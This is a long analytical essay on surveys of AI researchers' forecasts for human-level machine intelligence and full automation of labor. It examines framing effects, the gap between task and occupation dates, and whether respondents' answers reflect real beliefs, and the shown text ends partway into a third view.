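The 2023 answers look much more like a stretch. Doubling 5, 20 and 50 years gives 10, 40 and 100, and the fixed-years medians reach 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates grows from 15 years to 30, so the fixed-years group gives later dates and a wider range in years.

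On both forms, the 10% date is a quarter as far away as the 50% date, so the range is proportionally the same. Whether the fixed-years group is more uncertain therefore depends on whether uncertainty should be measured in years or as a ratio. A researcher who says "10 to 40 years" gives a range 15 years wider than one who says "5 to 20", but both ranges span a factor of four. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how many years of uncertainty researchers admit to, because the answer is twice as large on one form as on the other.

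The change was less uniform in 2016. The 10% date moved from 15 years to 20, a factor of 1.3, and the 50% date moved from 40 to roughly 60, a factor of 1.5. Neither survey shows how the dates move between 50% and 90%, because the median fixed-years answer for HLMI is still no higher than 50% at the longest horizon. Forecasts for occupations closer to automation cover some of that range.

### Shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers

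Adamczewski illustrates the framing effect with the job of retail salesperson, a useful example because most respondents expect machines to be able to do it within their own lifetimes. On the 2023 fixed-years form, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of being able to do the job by 2043. On the fixed-probabilities form, at least 85% of respondents put the even chance in 2043 or earlier.

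The two groups differ even more about when the job is nearly certain to be automated. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while more than 85% of respondents to the other form put the 90% date before then.

The 2016 medians allow the same kind of comparison for several milestones without curve fitting. In each row below, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for the stated chance falls on a year that the fixed-years group also judged. If the framing made no difference, the last two columns would match.

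| Milestone, 2016 survey | Years ahead | Fixed-probabilities form | Fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 10% | 3% |

For truck drivers, the two groups agree about the midpoint and disagree only about when automation becomes nearly certain, so the framing changes only the width of the forecast. For surgeons, the whole forecast moves, and the fixed-years group gave about half the chance that the other group did at both 10 and 50 years. The largest proportional difference in the table is for AI researchers, where one group gave five times the chance that the other did. Respondents should know this job better than any other, so familiarity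 with the work evidently didn't prevent the effect.

The gap is harder to measure for FAOL. In 2023, the median fixed-probabilities respondent put a 10% chance 40 years away, and the median fixed-years respondent gave a 10% chance within 50 years. That difference is proportionally much smaller than the doubling for HLMI, but it covers only the low end of the curve. The fixed-years form for FAOL stops at 50 years, when its median is still 10%, so the medians can't show how far apart the two groups' dates for a 50% chance are.

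Respondents with the earliest dates reach higher probabilities within the years the form covers. On the fixed-probabilities form, the earliest 15% gave FAOL a 50% chance within 20 years. On the fixed-years form, the corresponding respondents gave it 30% or more within 20 years. The HLMI medians at 20 years show the same drop, from 50% to 30%. So there is a framing gap for FAOL, and it may be as large as the one for HLMI, but the answers at the low end understate it.

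### Nearer and narrower tasks

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. The fixed-years form asked about 10, 20 and 50 years. The gap between the two framings varies a lot by task. The fixed-probabilities group thought AI had an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay within 7 years, while the fixed-years group's median didn't reach 50% until 20 years. For translating a newly discovered language using a single parallel text, both groups put the even chance at 20 years.

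Across the tasks, the midpoints moved only a little. For 15 of the 32, the fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years, so the other group's median probability at 10 years should have been 50% if the framing made no difference. It was below 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three, which leans slightly toward later dates. The groups were small. *Forecasting AI Progress* tabulates many of these 2016 answers, with 10 to 29 people for each task and form.

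The dates for a 90% chance moved much more. For 28 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance was at most 20 years away. If the two framings agreed, the fixed-years group's median probability at 20 years would be at least 90% for all 28 tasks, but it was lower for 21 of them. For playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a human novice, the fixed-probabilities group expected a 90% chance within 15 years, while the fixed-years group gave 50% within 20. The overall pattern matches the truck driver forecasts, with similar dates for a 50% chance under both framings but a longer wait for a 90% chance under fixed years.

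In 2019, Zhang and her colleagues asked about a similar set of milestones but offered 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, and the fixed-years group no longer gave consistently later dates. Nine milestones had a fixed-probabilities median of exactly 5 or 10 years for an even chance, allowing a direct comparison. The fixed-years group's median probability at that point was above 50% for six of them, meaning earlier dates, and below 50% for three. The difference at high probabilities also nearly disappeared. Six milestones had a 90% date of 10 years in the fixed-probabilities group, and the fixed-years group's median probabilities for those milestones at 10 years ranged from 80% to 98%.

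For the history essay, the gap between the two framings reversed. In 2016 the fixed-years group's forecast was 13 years later than the fixed-probabilities group's. In 2019 the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave an even chance within 5 years, compared with 10 years in the fixed-probabilities group.

This suggests that the particular years printed on the form matter, and not just whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. If so, no fixed correction, such as "add 17 years", would convert one kind of answer into the other. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because each 2019 group had between 11 and 26 people and the researchers changed other things at the same time. The essay became a ten-page one for a college class, and milestones had to be "achieved and made public" instead of merely feasible. Both 2019 groups read the new wording, so it can't by itself have caused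 a difference between them, but it might have reduced the effect of the form by making the task easier to picture.

Nobody has run an experiment that asks some respondents how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years and others how likely it is within, say, 25, 50 and 100 years.

### What random assignment can and can't show

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one form of the question, and more than 1,700 people answered the HLMI question in 2023, so the form, rather than chance, caused the twofold difference. The surveyors drop inconsistent answers after the assignment, which could make the groups slightly less alike, but they dropped too few in 2023 to produce a gap this large.

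"The form" here means everything that differs between the two versions, including the direction of the question, the numbers shown, and any earlier timing questions, since each person kept one framing for the whole survey. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences and can't separate the effect of each.

The comparison cannot show that any particular researcher is inconsistent, because no respondent dated HLMI on both forms. But the group results imply that some would be if they answered both. For the retail salesperson, at least 85% of respondents on the fixed-probabilities form gave automation an even chance or better by 2043. On the fixed-years form, at least a quarter gave it 30% or less, so at most 75% could have given it an even chance or better. If the two groups are alike, at least 10% of researchers would give an even chance or better on the fixed-probabilities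 form and less than that on the fixed-years form.

The true minimum may be as high as 35%, depending on how many fixed-years respondents answered exactly 50%. There is no maximum, so the figures are consistent with either a drastic change in a minority of respondents or a modest change in all of them. Answers from the 49 researchers who responded in both 2016 and 2019 might have shown which occurred, but each researcher got the same framing both times.

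## View one: the wide ranges report real uncertainty

The simplest explanation for the wide ranges is that researchers don't know when HLMI will arrive, and their answers reflect that. On this view, someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years takes all three dates seriously. Researchers disagree with each other because nobody has strong enough evidence to settle the question, and the way a survey asks it slightly shifts beliefs they already hold.

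Grace and colleagues read their results roughly this way, writing that some of the widest agreement in the 2023 survey was on "how wide-open possibilities for the future appear to be". In the preprint, they treat disagreement about catastrophic outcomes as a sign that no strong evidence, understood by all experts, makes such outcomes certain or implausible. The same reasoning would apply to disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive.

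In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers the criticism that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI by arguing that the guesses they gave in the survey are still informative. She says people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and hearing "the real uncertainty from AI researchers" showed that this was wrong. She also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology depends on a guess about the future. In her view, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than a policymaker's own unacknowledged guess.

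Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, and lists two of the survey's most serious weaknesses: the answers change with the framing of the question, and respondents disagree widely. All of this is consistent with real uncertainty, because people who don't know when something will happen will usually name the wrong year, and ought to give a wide range.

This view requires that respondents understood the questions and meant their answers. To check understanding, AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud as they took the survey, explaining what they thought the questions meant and how they were answering. That should catch misread questions, but it is less useful for checking whether people held a belief before the survey, since they can explain a number they first thought of a minute ago.

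### How much of the spread comes from the form

In 2023, the two question forms gave waits for an even chance of HLMI that differed by a factor of two. Answers to a single form varied much more. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the fixed-probabilities answers, the latest even-chance date in the middle 70% is about seven times as far away as the earliest, and the median 90% date is ten times as far away as the median 10% date. The difference between the forms can't have caused this spread, because all of these answers came from the same form.

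The variance rule from the two-respondent example gives a rough idea of how much the form matters when the two halves are pooled. Because we are comparing factors, it is easier to work with the logarithms of the dates. A factor of two is a distance of 0.69 on that scale, so each half of the sample lies about 0.35 from the overall mean, and the form contributes a variance of 0.35², or 0.12. If the dates within one form follow a bell curve on the same scale, a factor of seven across the middle 70% implies a variance of about 0.90. So the form's share of the variation in even-chance dates is

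0.12 / (0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 12%

This assumes that respondents in the fixed-years group disagree with each other as much as those in the other group do. The share falls to about 7% if we also count each respondent's own uncertainty, using the median answers as a guide.

The 12% could understate the effect of wording. The factor of two is a difference between group averages, and individual forecasts may shift by more, in either direction. Other changes of wording may also matter more. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance 24 years away for all tasks and 93 years away for all occupations, nearly four times as long.

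Such a comparison rules out the form as the main source of the spread, but it doesn't show that the spread reflects what researchers believe. If everyone had picked a number at random between 5 and 60, the answers on a single form would vary about as widely as the real ones do. To show that the answers are more than noise, defenders of this view need evidence that the answers respond to something outside the survey.

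### Dates that follow events

The best evidence of this kind is how the pooled dates have moved between surveys. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical, so changes in wording can't explain much of the movement.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

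The even-chance date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and even that change may not be meaningful. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then got 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. Over the next 14 months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. In the December 2024 survey it was 2042.

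Between 2016 and 2022, the pooled forecast of the time until human-level AI fell from 45 years to 37, slightly more than the time that had passed, so the forecast date barely moved. This is some evidence that researchers were reporting real beliefs, because repeating the same number of years would have made the date six years later.

Suppose someone accepted the 2016 forecast and learned nothing in the next six years except that HLMI hadn't arrived. A gamma curve through the two 2016 dates gives HLMI about a 6.5% chance of arriving by 2022. Since it didn't, this person should drop that part of the curve and scale up the remaining 93.5%. The updated forecast reaches 10% when the old curve reaches 6.5% + 0.1 × 93.5%, or about 16%, which is in 2029. It reaches 50% in about 2065. The dates in the 2022 survey were 2029 and 2060. The first matches the updated forecast, and the second is about five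 years earlier, as we would expect after some encouraging progress. The match may be partly luck, because it depends on a curve drawn through two points and most of the 2022 respondents had not taken part in 2016.

The occupations question does worse on this test. The same calculation moves both FAOL dates about five years later between 2016 and 2022, but they actually moved by 14 and 26 years. It's hard to think of news from those years that would make researchers more optimistic about tasks and much more pessimistic about jobs. Defenders of this view can point to the small samples of 97 FAOL answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

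Many narrower forecasts also moved later. Of 18 tasks whose forecasts Grace and colleagues compare with those from 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, as did three of the four named occupations. Part of this shift is unavoidable because respondents answer in years from the present. If people in 2016 expected machines to do a task by 2021, any date given in 2022 is later, even if respondents think machines can already do it.

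### How solid the 2023 drop is

Grace and colleagues tested the drop in the fixed-probabilities group with Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after trimming the highest and lowest answers from each. The trimming keeps a few answers of "never" from dominating the result. The trimmed average wait for an even chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years (p = .0001). The passage of time explains only about one of those years. The form of the question doesn't explain the drop either, since even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was earlier than the pooled 2022 forecast.

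The FAOL forecast also moved earlier, by a trimmed average of 37.5 years (p = .0052), though the interval runs from 13 to 62 years. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. But respondents expected most of these tasks within about a decade, so those forecasts could not have moved 13 years earlier.

If researchers were responding to ChatGPT and similar systems, their forecasts about language should have moved most, and the same set of tests offers some evidence that they did. Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed significantly, all toward earlier dates, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Five of the seven tasks involve language or speech, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room and writing a bestseller, although only about a third of the 32 do. But the date for a robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres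 also moved significantly, and the date for writing a good high-school history essay did not (p = .09).

Publicity could also cause a shared shift. In the year before the 2023 survey, companies released new AI systems, two open letters about the dangers of AI got wide publicity, and several countries made their first moves toward regulation. A researcher might have moved their dates earlier after studying GPT-4 closely, or merely after noticing that everyone was talking about AI.

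Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents weren't simply repeating the headlines. If they had been, their estimates of the danger should have risen after the open letters. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. The median answers about whether technological progress would explode after HLMI also stayed the same. These results support the view but don't settle it, because people who fall back on familiar round numbers could also produce unchanging medians of 5%, 20% and 80%.

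The bigger problem is that an average can move when only some people have changed their minds. If a third of respondents had carefully reconsidered their forecasts and the rest had typed arbitrary numbers in both years, the pooled date could still have moved many years earlier. The actual shift is good evidence that some of the answers reflect real beliefs about timing, but it doesn't show how many respondents hold such beliefs, or whether their 10% and 90% dates are as meaningful as their midpoints.

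### Whether the sample changed instead

Another objection is that the four venues AI Impacts added in 2023 could have pulled the pooled date forward without anyone changing their mind, if researchers at those venues expected HLMI much sooner.

But Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI dates from the old and new venues were only about three months apart. Since 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original conferences, adding the new venues can have changed the pooled date by only a month or two. The FAOL dates were 6.3 years apart, but that gap could explain only two or three years of the 48-year drop.

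This check can't show whether the two original conferences had attracted different people since the previous survey, because both groups answered in October 2023. But a year's turnover would have to be very unusual to move the average by 13 years, especially as time in the field had no significant effect on the HLMI dates people gave. Surveying the same people twice would be a more direct test.

### Extrapolating from progress in each field

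If researchers hold real beliefs about AI progress, asking about them indirectly should lead to a similar date as asking directly. Grace and colleagues tried the indirect approach by asking respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, and for how long. They then asked how much of the gap between the area's performance and human-level performance had closed since the respondent started working in it.

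Suppose a researcher has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a quarter of the distance. At a constant pace, the whole distance takes 5 / 0.25 = 20 years, so 15 remain. Grace and colleagues made this projection for each respondent and took the median, so the three people who said their field had made no progress don't distort the result. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years when researchers forecast HLMI directly.

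The calculation doesn't account for acceleration in progress. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Grace and colleagues therefore regard the 19 years as an overestimate for the typical area. The figure may also include years already worked. Their printed formula divides the time worked by the fraction covered, which gives the total time since the researcher started, and they don't mention subtracting the time worked. If they didn't subtract it, the typical wait from 2023 would be nearer 14 years, because the median respondent had worked in the area for five years.

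Even if 19 is the right number, its closeness to 24 is hard to interpret. HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, so it should arrive when the slowest necessary field reaches human level. With a median of 19 years, half of the projections are longer than that. Grace and colleagues point out that the areas don't correspond exactly to tasks. Some are goals, like speech recognition, and others are methods, like reinforcement learning, which might never reach human level if other methods succeed first. They argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or much later than AI as a whole.

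By that standard, the 93-year forecast for FAOL is surprising. The projection supports the HLMI answers only if we have a reason, other than the closeness of the numbers, to compare it with them and not with FAOL. The projection and the HLMI answers also come from the same pool of researchers, and a person who is too optimistic about AI in general will probably overstate both their own field's progress and how soon HLMI will arrive.

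Forecasts from explicit models also support this view. Grace and colleagues list several from a literature review by the research group Epoch AI. A model that uses biological brains to estimate how much computing power AI will need has a median year of 2052, and one based on simulating a whole brain has a median of 2064. Others give dates after 2100, and one based on how often researchers have important insights gives a date after 3000. The people who built these models had to spell out their assumptions and still ended up centuries apart, so the survey's wide ranges needn't be a sign of careless answers. But part of the models' disagreement is about what to forecast, since some forecast AI that transforms the economy and others forecast AI that is fully general.

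## View two: most answers are made up when the question is asked

On another view, most respondents had no dates for human-level AI in mind until the survey asked for them. For example, a researcher who works on image segmentation might read the definition of HLMI and think of the first thing that comes to mind, perhaps a new chatbot or a robot that still can't fold a shirt. The researcher then enters 5, 20 and 50 in the three boxes. These answers are honest, but the researcher has thought about them for only half a minute.

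Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, and he doubts that most people who answer these surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". He was talking about the questions on extinction, but the questions about dates are no easier, and respondents aren't asked for reasons there either.

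People who make up an answer on the spot still use what they know, so their answers aren't random. In October 2023, many of them would have thought of ChatGPT. The pooled date could therefore have moved 13 years earlier even if hardly anyone had a forecast before opening the survey, which weakens the best evidence for the first view. If most answers are made up on the spot, they should depend heavily on what the survey brings to mind, even when this leads to combinations of answers that few people would accept on reflection.

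### Earlier research on improvised answers

The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers fitted a model in which a minority had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

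AI researchers may also answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it. People most often skipped the question about how many years it would take until machines could do an AI researcher's job, but 90% still answered it.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a similar problem with preferences. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had a settled ranking of the bets, choosing and pricing should have given the same order. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to argue that people often construct a preference while they answer, and that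 the kind of answer requested affects the result. AI researchers' forecasts could likewise depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability.

Percentages are also hard to interpret. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that some people who answer 50% mean only that they have no idea. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) that most people in a large survey of older Americans rounded to the nearest 5%, while some rounded much more coarsely. They proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range. If someone only ever says 0%, 50% or 100%, an answer of 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

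In the 2023 data, at most 15% of respondents on the fixed-years form can have used 50% to mean "no idea" about full automation of labor (FAOL) within 20 years, because at most 15% gave it more than a 30% chance. Using 50% this way could matter more for HLMI, because 50% was the median answer for 40 years. Some of the respondents who answered 50% may have thought HLMI was as likely as not by then, and others may have had no idea.

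The most extreme example of an unstable answer about AI comes from *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues. As Grace and colleagues describe it, college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

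Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once. In her 2023 survey, four differently worded questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10%. This is some evidence that AI researchers' answers don't depend entirely on the wording, although 5% is an easy number to give for something that seems unlikely but possible.

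### Dates for all jobs and all tasks

The strongest evidence that respondents improvise is that their dates for HLMI and FAOL are far apart and in the wrong order.

Suppose HLMI arrives in 2047 and machines can do every task. A surgeon operates, decides when not to operate, reassures patients and changes the plan when something goes wrong. All of these are tasks, so machines can do the surgeon's job, and the same argument applies to every other job. All occupations are therefore automatable by 2047 at the latest. They could become automatable earlier, because there may be tasks that no occupation requires. So for any year *t*, a consistent person should accept that

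P(FAOL by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*)

A former AI Impacts employee discusses the puzzle in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, Grace originally meant "task" so broadly that any occupation would count as one complicated task. The dates for HLMI and full automation of labor should then be similar, with HLMI later if they differ.

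The wording of the FAOL question supports this reading. Under that wording, an occupation counts as automatable once someone could build machines that do "the task" better than people and at lower cost. Here an occupation is called a task, and the machines don't have to exist yet. The HLMI form asks when HLMI will exist, so this difference should make the FAOL dates earlier, if it has any effect.

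In all four AI Impacts surveys, the pooled FAOL date was much later. For 2016, the table uses 2136, the earlier of the two occupation dates that Grace and colleagues give.

| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years | Wait for occupations divided by wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
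| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but both dates have also moved closer to the present. The wait for occupations has grown relative to the wait for tasks from each survey to the next, so the narrower gap doesn't mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

The gap appears in the raw 2023 answers within each framing, so neither curve fitting nor the difference between the framings explains it. On the fixed-years form, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. The gap was proportionally largest for the early dates. The median wait for a 10% chance was eight times as long for occupations as for tasks, while the wait for a 90% chance was twice as long.

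AI Impacts asked each person only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but we can again calculate the minimum share who would have done so if asked both. On the fixed-probabilities form, at least 85% of HLMI respondents put a 50% chance no more than 50 years away, and at least half of FAOL respondents put it at least 70 years away. If the two groups are alike, at least 35% of researchers would give both answers, dating the automation of all jobs at least 20 years after machines could do every task. The same calculation comparing the two framings for retail salespeople gave a minimum of only 10%.

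The choice between "task" and "occupation" also accounts for more of the spread than the choice of framing does. The medians of 20 and 70 years differ by a factor of 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, each lies 0.63 from the midpoint, which contributes a variance of 0.63², or about 0.39. Using the middle 70% of answers as before, the average variance among people who answered the same question is about 1.07. If the two questions have equal weight, the wording's share of the variation in even-chance dates is

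0.39 / (0.39 + 1.07) ≈ 27%

By the same calculation, the framing accounted for about 12% of the variation in HLMI forecasts. Most of the variation is still between people who answered the same question, but a quarter is a lot for a change that should hardly matter.

### Other explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 survey still considers the cause unclear and says that differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. If one of these differences explains the gap, respondents might hold sound beliefs about both events.

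One difference is that the FAOL form leaves out the assumption of undisrupted science, so FAOL respondents could allow for a world war or an economic collapse. But a 20% chance of a disruption that stopped AI progress would only lower a 30% chance to 24%. To lower it to 2%, disruption would have to stop human-level AI in 14 of every 15 cases where it would otherwise arrive within 20 years. The mean answers, 34.7% and 12.3%, are closer together, but disruption would still have to stop it in almost two-thirds of those cases.

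Few researchers can have expected that much disruption. The former AI Impacts employee doubts that nuclear war, catastrophic climate change or a pandemic much worse than COVID is likely enough over these periods, and notes that COVID didn't set AI back by decades. The gap was already 75 years in 2016, before the campaign group PauseAI existed, so respondents probably weren't expecting campaigners to stop AI development. The post's author also suspects that most respondents didn't read the question closely enough to notice that the assumption was missing.

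The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents give dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expect to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just written 80 years for that last job can't sensibly write 30 for all jobs. The HLMI form has no step that makes people think of the hardest task. If this explains the gap, the less popular FAOL date may be the more carefully considered one.

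But the last-job question can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in the dates researchers gave for specific jobs before they were asked that question. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that the pooled dates for two of the four jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than those for any of the 39 narrower tasks in the survey. The date for HLMI was earlier than the date for one of those tasks, solving a famous open problem in mathematics. So one group of researchers expected machines to be able to do AI research later than another group expected them to be able to do everything.

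The two groups may also have pictured different things. The preprint of the 2023 paper, which the post quotes, lists two possible misreadings suggested by the test interviews. People may think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may estimate when employers will actually replace workers, despite the form's instructions not to.

One commenter under the post made the second mistake despite having both definitions, reasoning that FAOL should come slightly after HLMI because adoption follows feasibility. But a gap of 50 years or more would mean that employers kept hiring people for half a century after machines could do all their work better and more cheaply. The dates for single jobs also count against this explanation. On the 2023 fixed-probabilities form, at least 85% of respondents gave an even chance of automating the retail salesperson's job within 20 years. If the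 word "occupation" made people think about adoption, and adoption added 50 years, these dates should have been much later. The explanation therefore holds only if respondents didn't start thinking about adoption until they reached the phrase "full automation of labor".

Physical work doesn't explain the gap well either. An AI researcher's job requires little manual skill, but respondents still gave it a later date than HLMI. The 39 tasks included folding laundry, installing the wiring in a house and running a five-kilometre race, so at least some respondents had seen that tasks could be physical. But each person saw only four of the 39, so many may have seen none of these.

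The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified, while jobs also include broad and vague responsibilities. This fits the finding that respondents expected machines to do an AI researcher's whole job later than they expected them to produce a machine learning paper. It would also explain why the examples matter. According to the post, respondents give dates for four of the 39 tasks before giving one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that all but six of the 39 had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who has just dated four such tasks may take "every task" to mean every task of that kind.

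If so, the two groups answered different questions, and each may have had a real opinion about the question it thought it was asked. This is the best argument against the claim that researchers made up their dates. A defender of the second view could reply that someone who had already thought about machines outperforming people at everything wouldn't need four examples to know what "everything" includes. A respondent whose understanding of the question depends on the examples probably had no answer to it beforehand.

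*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests comparing respondents who saw only easy tasks before the HLMI question with those who saw at least one hard task. If the second group gave later dates for HLMI, the examples must have influenced their answers. The data are public, but the post doesn't report the comparison. The post also suggests asking the same people about both HLMI and FAOL to see whether they notice the contradiction and which date they change.

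### How much thought respondents had given to timing

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. If few respondents had studied the question, many probably worked out their answers while filling in the form. Grace and colleagues report the figure for a different reason, to reassure readers that the sample was not full of people with an ideological interest in the future of AI.

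However, the share of respondents with their own views about timing may be larger than 7.6%, perhaps much larger. AI Impacts gives the answer options for a similar question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The highest option, chosen by 10.3%, was "a great deal", with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". The next was "a lot", with the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". If the timing question used the same scale, the 7.6% leaves out everyone who chose "a lot".

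People can also know things that bear on the date without having thought about the date. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make robots grasp objects knows a lot about one obstacle to HLMI. Turning that knowledge into the dates by which HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely is a separate task, and the whole survey takes about 16 minutes.

Critics can also point to the many answers of exactly 0% or 100%. On the fixed-years form, the median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the respondents answered 0%. Adamczewski also found that more than a quarter gave a 100% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Taken literally, a 100% answer expresses complete certainty, which few AI researchers can have about what will happen 50 years from now.

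Rounding probably explains a lot of these answers. Someone who thinks there is a 0.3% chance and wants to enter a whole number will type 0. Grace says in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that it wouldn't surprise her if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent, although she was writing about extinction. So 0% for FAOL within 10 years can be a reasonable way to say "almost certainly not". If at least half of a group gives this answer, its members seem to share an opinion about the near future, even if they have none about 2116.

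The zeros for longer periods are harder to justify. At least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, roughly the time between the first home computers and ChatGPT. Some of them may believe that machines will never do certain jobs, and others may have typed zero because the question seemed far-fetched, but their answers look the same in the data.

### Vague beliefs and missing ones

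Adamczewski remarked that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but he considers this a rather philosophical point. He thinks analysts have to combine the differently worded answers anyway to get useful results.

An undefined opinion, though, doesn't exist until someone asks for it, while an unstable one already exists but changes easily. If someone with an unstable opinion answered both forms in one sitting, the answers should agree, even if both were different a month later. If the opinion was undefined, the answers could disagree within minutes. The surveys can't separate these cases because no respondent answers twice.

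Defenders of the first view can reply that a belief may be real but vague. Someone who walks past a town hall every day may have no exact figure for its height. They might say 20 metres if asked in metres and 80 feet (about 24 metres) if asked in feet. Both answers come from the same rough impression of a building several storeys high. That impression would hardly explain an answer of 300 feet, and even if it is vague, the person still knows that the building is taller than its front door.

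Similarly, a researcher with a vague belief about HLMI may find a range of cumulative curves reasonable, rather than just one. The researcher might accept any chance between 20% and 40% for HLMI within 20 years and have no strong reason to choose one number over another. Such a person could answer 25% on Monday and 35% on Thursday, round to the nearest ten, or give slightly different dates on the two forms, and none of this would show that the belief is missing.

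A vague belief still excludes some answers. The researcher in this example should reject 2% and 80%. News that bears directly on AI progress should shift the whole band, or at least narrow it. The researcher should also accept any comparison that holds for every curve in the band. On every curve, the chance of HLMI by 2063 is at least as high as the chance by 2043, so a vague belief doesn't justify answering otherwise. Likewise, a researcher who understands the two definitions should not put the chance that machines can do every job below the chance that they can do every task.

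By this standard, the framing gap doesn't count much against the forecasts, because a researcher who expects HLMI "in a few decades" could accept a 50% chance within 20 years or within 40.

The gap between tasks and occupations is too large and too one-sided for vagueness alone to explain. A vague belief that covered both medians would have to range from 20 to 70 years for an even chance, and from 2% to 30% for the chance within 20 years. A belief that vague would be of little use to a student deciding whether to train for a job that machines might take over within 20 years. If people picked numbers at random from the same range, the two groups would give similar answers on average. The words "task" and "occupation", or the questions that come before them, must have led the two groups toward opposite ends of the range.

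## View three: the beliefs are real, but each question format distorts them

On this third view, researchers do have beliefs about when HLMI will arrive, but every question format distorts what they report. If a format shifts the dates in a consistent direction, an analyst who knew the size of the shift might be able to correct for it and recover what the researchers think. In the same way, someone who knows their bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy can subtract two kilos.

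Disagreement between the question formats is not enough to show how each one distorts the answers, because one or both could be wrong. AI Impacts says in *Chance date bias*, its short page on the framing gap, that it has not seen the effect outside AI forecasts and does not know which framing is more reliable. But psychologists have compared similar formats on questions with known answers, and their results predict how each format should affect AI dates.

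### Setting a range and judging one

Researchers choose the dates themselves on the fixed-probabilities form, but on the fixed-years form they judge dates that someone else chose. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, gave students a similar pair of tasks. Twenty students each typed 120 ranges for the populations of countries, giving the smallest range that they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained the true population. Another twenty saw these ranges and said how likely each one was to contain the true population.

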